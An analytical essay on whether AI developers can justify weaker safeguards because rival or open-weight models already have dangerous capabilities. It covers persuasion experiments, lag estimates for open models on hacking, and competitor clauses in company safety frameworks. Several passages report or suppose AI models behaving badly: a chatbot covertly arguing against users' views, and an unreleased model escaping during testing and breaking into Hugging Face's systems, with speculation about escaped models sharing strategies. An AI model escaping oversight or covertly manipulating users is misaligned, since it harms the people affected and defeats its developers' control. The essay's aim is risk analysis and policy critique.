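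Collecting the conversations is an obstacle too. At the $2.39 that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation on Prolific, 56,283 of them would cost about $135,000. A government could easily afford that, but an individual probably couldn't and would need somebody else to publish the data or the finished system. The AI Security Institute has kept most transcripts from its 2026 experiments private, partly because Hackenburg and colleagues warn that others could use them to train persuasive models.

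By the time the study appeared, there was also a newer version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, which shifted opinions by 11.8 points. The improved Llama had therefore matched an older closed model but still trailed a newer one. The 2026 experiments included no open-weight models. A developer could cite the *Science* study to show that a well-funded team could probably get an open model to the level of a closed one from the year before, but not that anyone with a laptop can match the best models of 2026.

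### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers assigned people to hear an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

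The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is easy compared with getting somebody's attention.

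If the policy rarely came up, the chatbot had few chances to argue, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that covert arguments are weak when people hear them. This hardly matters for predicting what would happen in real life, since most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. But the effect could be larger for subjects people often ask about, such as their health or a war in the news.

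A one-point shift can also affect many people. If a chatbot had 10 million users and shifted 1% of them, it would change 100,000 opinions, and its operator would pay nothing extra for attention because the users were already there. Very few organisations could do this. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get its users, so the ability to persuade millions of people covertly belongs mainly to companies with popular chatbots and to anyone who can secretly alter those chatbots. A developer with a popular chatbot couldn't honestly cite the experiment as proof that others can already do the same, though it could cite it for the separate argument that the harm would probably be small.

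### Looking for it in real campaigns

If persuasive AI is available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects should be visible somewhere. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world.

The documented cases mostly fit that view. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a self-described expert community in Israel, whose "sovereignty" index favoured Russia. The campaign was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In October the company reported two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which involved fake journalists and a false think tank. These cases show that hostile groups can get access to a capable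 model. They are weaker evidence of how persuasive such a model can be, because much of the activity was posts, comments and articles, while the strongest experimental results come from conversations.

That may be changing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations. As with cyberattacks, a moderate effect would be hard to see. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lack of visible persuasion is good evidence against enormous effects but weak evidence against effects that could decide a close election.

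### How companies' safety frameworks treat it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it that April, tracks three areas, and persuasion isn't one of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had not even kept persuasion as a "Research Category", its label for risks it watches less formally.

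OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and the company said it had safeguards to support this rule. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

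OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for a closed model, but a usage policy can't restrain someone who runs an open-weight one. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models four months after dropping the persuasion category, so it had no persuasion threshold to check them against.

The new framework also tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The novelty condition makes availability part of the test, because a danger that already exists elsewhere doesn't qualify. Whether persuasion is novel depends on the baseline. Political persuasion is old, but holding a separate, well-informed argument with each of a million voters for 5 cents apiece is new. Persuasion less clearly meets the last condition,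 because most of the measured effect fades within months, although votes cast before then still count.

By August 2026, OpenAI was revising the framework again, though cyber risk had prompted the change. Constantin (2026) reported that month in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the revision followed signs that OpenAI's Astra model was close to the critical cyber threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework as the one it had used to assess the model.

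In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. A company with a threshold for manipulation has to measure how well its models persuade, and can then compare them with people, adverts or other models. If it has no threshold, it can release a more persuasive model without having to show that others could already do the same.

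## How quickly the evidence expires

In early July 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 beat it in official tests later that month, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. A developer still comparing its new model with GLM-5.2 in September would have been using a baseline two models out of date. How quickly a baseline goes out of date depends mainly on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

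### Measuring a lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a tester takes an open-weight model, finds the first closed model that did equally well, and counts the time between their release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores, on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was about 4.3 months.

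That example comes from *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects about 110 such lags from 17 benchmarks. The post measures each lag as the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. The scores it uses on each benchmark are usually five percentage points apart.

A lag measured this way is the age of the closed models that today's open models match, but most people want to know when open models will match today's closed ones. Averaging the lags for recent closed models tends to underestimate how long that will take, because slower open models aren't in the average yet. If a closed model is six months old, for example, the average can only include open models that matched it within six months.

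The result also depends on when companies choose to release their models. Axios reported in August that some American developers were slowing releases because of security risks. If one of them finishes a model in April but releases it in June, the measured lag shrinks by two months even though the open models are no better.

### AISI's study of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from June and DeepSeek V4-Pro from April, 4 to 7 months behind. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

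Most of the evidence came from 70 "narrow" tasks, which test particular skills such as reverse-engineering a compiled program or attacking a website. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 suit experts with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

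AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, generally with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro on this test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

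The difference between four months and seven may also mean less than it seems to. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If GLM-5.2 had fallen just short of Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, the tester would have had to match it to an older model, so a few failed tasks could have added two months to the lag.

The open models were much cheaper to use than the closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are estimates, since AISI ran the open models through other providers. Measuring the lag between closed and open models only in months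 omits this fall in price, which could make a capability affordable to many more people.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A more important limitation is that the newest closed models the open ones matched were from February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought much larger jumps in capability in April, and AISI says its result is "not predictive" of whether open models will repeat them.

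### Four to seven months after Mythos Preview

Anthropic warned in April that it would "not be long" before capabilities like those of Mythos Preview spread, in an announcement that Lambert later quoted. Adding AISI's lag to the model's announcement date gives something more definite:

7 April 2026 + 4 months = 7 August 2026

7 April 2026 + 7 months = 7 November 2026

GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August, 4.7 months after Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, the forecast was right. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, a match would have come in October at the earliest.

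One correct forecast is weak support for the method, though, because the window was three months wide. If a match had been equally likely at any time in the year after Mythos Preview, it would have had a one in four chance of falling within the window. Three correct forecasts in a row would be much more convincing, because that would happen by luck less than 2% of the time.

It isn't clear that this forecast was correct. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Lambert considers the threshold crossed "by all measures". But Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. On that index, open models still hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview two weeks before the forecast window closed. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so the five-point gap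 may not mean much.

Mantell and Stewart describe GLM-5.3 as level with the closed models of six to seven months ago, counting back from October. A lag counted to the present grows every month until the next open model arrives. On the scores they list, GLM-5.3's 160 falls between GPT-5.4, released in early March, and GPT-5.5, released in late April, so counting from those releases to GLM-5.3's own release would give a lag of roughly four to six months.

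The date also depended on one company's decisions. Z.ai could have withheld the weights for three months instead of two weeks, or never published them. The forecast would then have failed unless another developer had released a comparable model in time, even though Z.ai would have had the same model.

### Different tasks, different lags

Other measurements would have given different windows. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates by date, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives two more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate Lyptus Research study of AI hacking.

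| What the testers measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, narrow tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking, combined index | 6–7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Hacking, 291 tasks | 5.7 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder |
| General ability, combined index | 3, later 4 | Epoch AI, October 2025 and May 2026 |
| General ability, standard benchmarks | 4 | AISI, 2025 |
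| Software and research tasks, by length | Up to 8 | AISI, 2025 |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Furniture assembly from photos | 7 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice the lag on public ones. According to the LessWrong post, developers of open models may train towards well-known tests or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. AISI offers a similar explanation for the difference between its two estimates, but adds that open models may be worse at long tasks. Private benchmarks may also overstate the lag, because people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies serve the open models badly. Still, a developer who relies on public benchmarks will probably conclude too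 early that open models have caught up.

Testers disagree about whether open models are further behind on hacking than in general. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall, matching a model from December 2025, but about four months behind on hacking, where it matched one from February 2026. Epoch AI's estimates show a larger gap on hacking than in general. The trend is also uncertain. According to the LessWrong post, the general gap has grown since January 2025, while AISI finds that the hacking gap has narrowed. Both could be right, since they measured different tasks.

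None of these figures covers biological weapons or persuasion, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. So a developer can't use the lag for hacking to predict when open models will give novices the same help in a laboratory.

A capability takes longer to reach people with ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

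### What changes while somebody writes the report

A lag measures how far open models are behind closed ones, but the closed models keep improving too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks their progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

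In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. In November 2026, METR, which tests mostly software tasks, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

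If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

The next table uses this formula to show how much the time horizon would grow between a test and the day someone reads about it.

| Time since the test | Growth if it doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 6% | 11% |
| 3 months | 30% | 56% |
| 6 months | 68% | 142% |
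| 12 months | 183% | 487% |

At the faster rate, 16 minutes grows to 94 minutes in a year. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out, so little had changed by then. A trial with people takes much longer. Active Site ran its biology trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026. Nobody has shown that biological capability grows at the same rate as hacking capability, but if it did, the best models would have improved a lot before the results came out.

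The same lag in months can also correspond to different gaps in capability. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, a closed model that is four months ahead can handle tasks 1.4 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long.

These growth rates are rough. Leaving out a single model can move the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and experts estimated the length of most tasks instead of timing people on them. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder. At the 5.7-month doubling time in that study, this increase is equivalent to ten months of progress. A longer time horizon also doesn't mean a proportionate increase in danger, because AISI's tasks cover only some of what a real attack requires.

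AISI's narrow tasks are also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Lags measured on these tasks will therefore start to look shorter than they are.

### Claims that expire in both directions

A claim that only one developer's model has a capability usually becomes false when another developer catches up. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models completed some of them in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so a few months later. By late July, four released closed models and Kimi K3 had also completed The Last Ones, and UK AISI and CAISI noted that doing so was no longer exclusive to a small set of models.

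The claim that "everyone can already do this" can also become false, sometimes within days. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox, but these no longer worked on people who had installed the update. The claim that anyone with GLM-5.3 could break into a particular Firefox release may therefore have been true for only a few weeks. The broader claim that GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into attacks stays true for longer, but Mozilla could make it much less important by delivering its fixes faster.

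A claim that rests on a closed model can stop being true even faster, as soon as the service becomes unavailable, and can become true again when the service returns. A claim based on Claude Fable 5, for example, would have stopped being true in June.

The comparison can also fail because the best models have improved. In September there was decent evidence that open models had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. GLM-5.3 was as capable as it had been in August, but a developer with a model at the new level could no longer cite it as proof that the same capability was already widely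 available.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are released. If GLM-5.3 could break into an old, unpatched browser in August 2026, it will still be able to do so in 2030, probably at a lower cost. So a claim that people can use an open-weight model to do a specific thing to a specific target may hold for years, as long as the target stays the same. Claims about "the frontier" or "current software" go out of date sooner because what those terms refer to keeps changing.

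### Expiry dates and reasons to retest

Every availability claim should include the test date, the model versions and the task. It may also need an expiry date, depending on its content.

A claim that nobody else has a capability should expire at the short end of the measured lag, counted from the closed model's release. Counting from the test or the publication would make the claim last longer if testing was slow. For Mythos Preview, a four-month limit would have ended on 7 August, a week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. A seven-month limit would have ended in November, about ten weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. After the expiry date, people should stop relying on the claim until somebody has checked it again, though it may still be true.

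If a claim that others already have a capability depends on a closed model, the developer should check on the day of its decision that the service is still running with the same safeguards. If the claim depends on released weights, a fixed expiry date is less useful, because the weights won't get worse. But the target can change, and so can the model that the developer wants to release.

An expiry date based on a handful of past lags will sometimes be too late, so certain events should also trigger a retest:

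| Event | What may have changed | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger open-weight model comes out | More people may have the capability | Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks |
| A developer trains an existing model further | The model may do things it couldn't do before | A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed |
| Testers get better tools or a bigger budget | Earlier scores may be too low | GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon more than tripled |
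| The best models get nearly full marks | The test can't tell them apart | Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest narrow tasks every time |
| A developer withdraws or restricts a closed model | Fewer people may have the capability | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 |
| Defenders fix the flaws | The same model may do less harm | Firefox updates reached users |

Further training is the easiest of these to miss because the model may keep its name, as Mythos Preview did. After AISI had published results for the earlier version, the newer one completed the simulated attack Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

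Testers can't run a full comparison every time a new model appears, but they can cheaply screen the most likely candidates. At AISI's estimated prices, ten full runs on The Last Ones would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, plus staff time. If a new open model does clearly better than the one in the baseline, testers can then run the full comparison. They should define "clearly better" beforehand, or a developer could keep postponing a test whose result it might not like.

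Nobody will repeat a $1.9 million laboratory trial every four months. But researchers could give the same cheap written test to the models from the trial and to later models, and repeat the trial once scores had risen by an amount fixed in advance. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar for the Active Site trial and found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the participants. They had no threshold, however, so nobody was obliged to run the trial again.

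## Whether "others have it" means "we add no risk"

Suppose the evidence is recent and sound, and people outside a company really can do the dangerous thing with somebody else's model. The company may then conclude that its own safeguards no longer achieve anything. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues examined this argument in a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. It needs three premises:

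1. Another model has crossed the threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous.
2. That model has weaker safeguards.
3. Lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

The first premise is the availability claim itself, and a company can be right about it and wrong about the other two.

The second is fairly easy to check for an open-weight model, since anyone can download and test it, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3. A rival's closed model is much harder to check. A tester can see whether it refuses a request, but not whether its developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data or later bans suspicious accounts. Companies keep some of these measures secret. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and that bias may lead them to overrate their own and underrate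 a rival's.

The third premise is the biggest step, and whether it holds depends on the kind of harm.

### Attackers with a choice of models

The brief lists three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk from deliberate misuse to stay the same. This table gives the brief's conclusion on each and the best reply a company could make.

| Condition | Verdict | Why it may fail | Best reply |
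|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the other model | Questionable | They may know only the famous chatbots, and a model's dangerous abilities aren't always public | Serious attackers follow the field, and GLM-5.3's hacking skills were in the news at once |
| They can switch to it easily | Questionable, though switching is probably easy in most cases | An open-weight model may need rented computers and some technical skill | Hosting companies run open-weight models for anyone who pays |
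| Using both models adds nothing | Unlikely | Models with different strengths may do more together than either can alone | An attacker whose model can already do the whole job has little left to gain |

The replies on awareness and switching are convincing for a criminal gang, but much less so for somebody who has only used one popular chatbot. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model if they could. Sixty have heard of a rival's unprotected model, and 40 of those could get it working. The company's safeguards make no difference to these 40. If the company drops its safeguards, and half of the 60 who couldn't use the rival's model turn to its chatbot, the number of capable attackers rises from 40 to 70, even though others already had the capability.

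If all 100 belonged to gangs that already ran GLM-5.3, dropping the safeguards would add no attackers. A company that claims it adds no risk because others have the capability therefore has to say which attackers it means. The answer may differ between hacking, where many of the dangerous people are skilled, and biology, where the worry is often about novices.

The condition about using both models is the hardest to meet, because two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was better than Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but worse at building exploits, so an attacker with full access to both could divide the work. The small open model in the persuasion experiments also did much better with GPT-4o's help. The company's reply holds only if the rival's model is at least as good at every step that matters.

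A company could fairly object that these conditions are too strict. It only has to show that the increase in risk would be small, and a few attackers who had never heard of GLM-5.3 might not add much risk. This argument is reasonable for petty hacking, where a few more attackers cause a little more damage, but weak in biology, where one extra person could cause a catastrophe.

The argument is strongest when the risk is theft. If people can download an equally capable model for free, thieves gain little by stealing a closed one, and spending heavily to protect its weights achieves little. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to reflect this reasoning. According to Williams and colleagues, it seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to secure their weights, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

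### Accidents grow with the number of users

A model can also do harm that nobody intended, for example by giving bad medical advice or feeding a user's delusions. People who suffer this kind of harm didn't go looking for the least protected model. They were using whatever chatbot they had, so a rival's weaker safeguards do nothing to protect them or to use up the danger:

expected accidents = users × accidents per user

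Suppose a company has 50 million users and its safeguards keep serious accidents to one per million users a year, or 50 in total. A rival has 10 million users and five accidents per million, which is also 50. If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its accidents rise to 250 and the combined total rises from 100 to 300, even though the company could truthfully say that its product was no more dangerous than one already on the market.

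The one exception is people who switch from the rival to the company's equally risky product, since they would have as many accidents as before. But the 50 million existing customers would all face five times their previous risk.

The argument does even worse with models that escape their developer's control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If a second company runs a similar model and the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one event is

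1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

so the second model nearly doubles the risk. The increase would be smaller if both models had the same hidden flaw and tended to fail in the same situations. It could also be larger, because escaped models might exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse.

During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape was not catastrophic. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Hugging Face would have been no safer if another developer had been equally careless that week.

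For this kind of danger, a company has to base its case on its own models and precautions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does so for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. A rival's bad behaviour wouldn't make any of these claims more likely.

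### The clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All three companies have written some version of the argument into their safety policies, and the wording of Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's policies also allows for it.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A revision in October 2024 made this much easier, and the May 2025 version kept the change. The company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own share of the added risk would be small. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the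 overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 no longer contains that clause. Since Anthropic rewrote it in February, the policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic plans to keep its current protections against its models helping people with basic training make biological weapons. But once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop thieves backed by leading states, while promising only that it will itself do ambitious research towards unprecedented security. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

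The old clause was an exception to a demanding promise. Anthropic promises less in the new policy, so it has less need for an exception. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that promises to delay a model until its safeguards are ready would be strange if they had an unstated condition, "unless other groups are not also delaying".

In exchange, Anthropic has to explain itself more. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its regular Risk Reports must cover how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how much the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit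 Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these reports let the company signal that it considers the industry's risk too high. That is more than the old clause offered, but it only informs the public about the danger and doesn't reduce it.

The new policy also uses comparisons with competitors to raise standards. It calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or wait until it can.

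These commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't. But both commitments also depend on good evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often not have enough.

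OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune reported at the time that critics had singled out this part of the framework.

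These conditions are the strictest of the three companies', but one could inadvertently help people looking for a dangerous model. If OpenAI announced that it was relaxing its biology safeguards because a particular free model was just as dangerous and had none, those people would learn which model to use.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks, but the company may not keep the clause in the rewrite it announced in August.

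In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the idea that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer uses them. It also said it might lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

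The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in force since April 2026 still contains both ideas. It also lists other companies' public models among the factors that can make a misuse risk acceptable. It says that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It doesn't say what Google DeepMind would do about attackers who don't know about those models or can't run them.

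For models that might escape control or automate AI research, however, the framework doesn't include rivals' models among the factors for judging a deployment's safeguards. That fits the arithmetic of the two independent 1% risks. The framework still allows comparisons with other companies when deciding how to protect such models' weights. This is harder to defend, because a model that can escape doesn't become safer when another company's model can escape too.

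### Has any company used its clause?

No company appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. In July 2026 Anthropic said that the situation it wants to prepare for, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI promised to announce publicly if it used the clause, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't. It didn't need the clause for gpt-oss either, because it judged that model to be below its High threshold. Google DeepMind's silence is weaker evidence, because it treats rivals' models as one of several factors in an internal assessment. The comparison could have changed a decision there without anyone outside the company noticing.

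A company can also get the same result by changing its policy. Under the 2025 clause, Anthropic would have had to declare that a rival had crossed a threshold with weaker safeguards. It replaced the promise in February 2026, before anyone had tested the clause.

### When everyone else does it

Some critics reject this reasoning on moral grounds. People may accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for driving slightly too fast in fast traffic, but hardly ever for endangering strangers' lives. A company that poisons a river can't defend itself by pointing to another polluter upstream. The critics add that the leading AI developers are few enough to negotiate with one another, so a company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed ignores the option that would help most.

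The reply is that a safeguard that changes nothing has drawbacks but no benefit. A filter against hacking questions also turns away people trying to repair their own software. If every attacker has moved to downloadable models, the filter protects nobody, and the company is turning these customers away only to feel blameless.

This reply is right when the safeguard really does change nothing. The factory's poison ends up in the river whatever the other factory does, whereas a chatbot that no attacker uses hurts nobody. But companies will seldom know that the effect is zero. At best they will know that it is too small to measure, and for the worst harms that isn't good enough. If removing a safeguard raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a thousand, the expected loss is

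0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives

and no benchmark or laboratory trial could detect such a small change in the chance. So the reply can justify dropping a filter on minor hacking questions, but it would take very strong evidence to justify dropping one on biological weapons.

Several companies can also cause a harm together even though no single company's contribution made a difference. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a type of cancer. Each employer can truthfully say that exposure at its mine made no difference, because the other four would have made the worker ill anyway.

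If one, two or three of the mines introduce protection, the worker still falls ill, because at least two dangerous mines remain. The worker stays healthy only if a fourth mine does the same. Each employer's excuse therefore depends on the others' failure to act, and if courts accepted it from all five, nobody would be responsible for the illness. Some legal systems avoid this by dropping the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct and holding every employer liable.

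The comparison is imperfect because dust from all five mines reached the worker's lungs, whereas if an attacker used only a rival's model, a company whose unused model had weak safeguards contributed nothing. The asbestos case fits better when people use several models on the same victim, for instance to make sexual images of someone without their consent. The brief also warns that a company could be in a worse legal position if it weakens a safeguard than if it never had one. It could hardly call the harm unforeseeable after recognising the danger.

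Regulators in other industries also compare risks, but they use a different baseline. Suppose established railways have three serious accidents per billion kilometres and one badly run line has nine. Under GAMAB, the European transport rule that allows no increase in risk, a new railway could have no more than three. Under a clause like the AI companies', its operator could argue that having nine adds little risk because another line already does. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

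Biosecurity is one field where people sometimes argue the way AI companies do. If several laboratories already work with a virus, experts may consider the added risk from one more to be relatively low. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, so a new one can't use lax security at the others as a reason to spend less on its own.

### A race to the bottom

The clauses could also change how the other companies behave. Suppose five developers have equally strong safeguards, and each has a clause that lets it weaken them if a competitor's are weaker. One drops its safeguards to save money. The second can then cite the first to drop its own, the third can cite both, and so on until all five have dropped them. The first can now cite the other four to argue that its decision added no risk. The least responsible company has set the standard for everyone, though none of the others broke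 a rule. The decline can also happen gradually, through small steps like those that multiplied the risk by 2.6 in the earlier example of ten releases.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent this decline. It would probably slow it when the other model is closed and has reasonable safeguards. It does much less when the other model is open-weight, because users can remove its safeguards altogether, and almost any safeguard then counts as more protective.

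Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Some companies may do more good by continuing to develop AI, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make this argument, and presumably most do.

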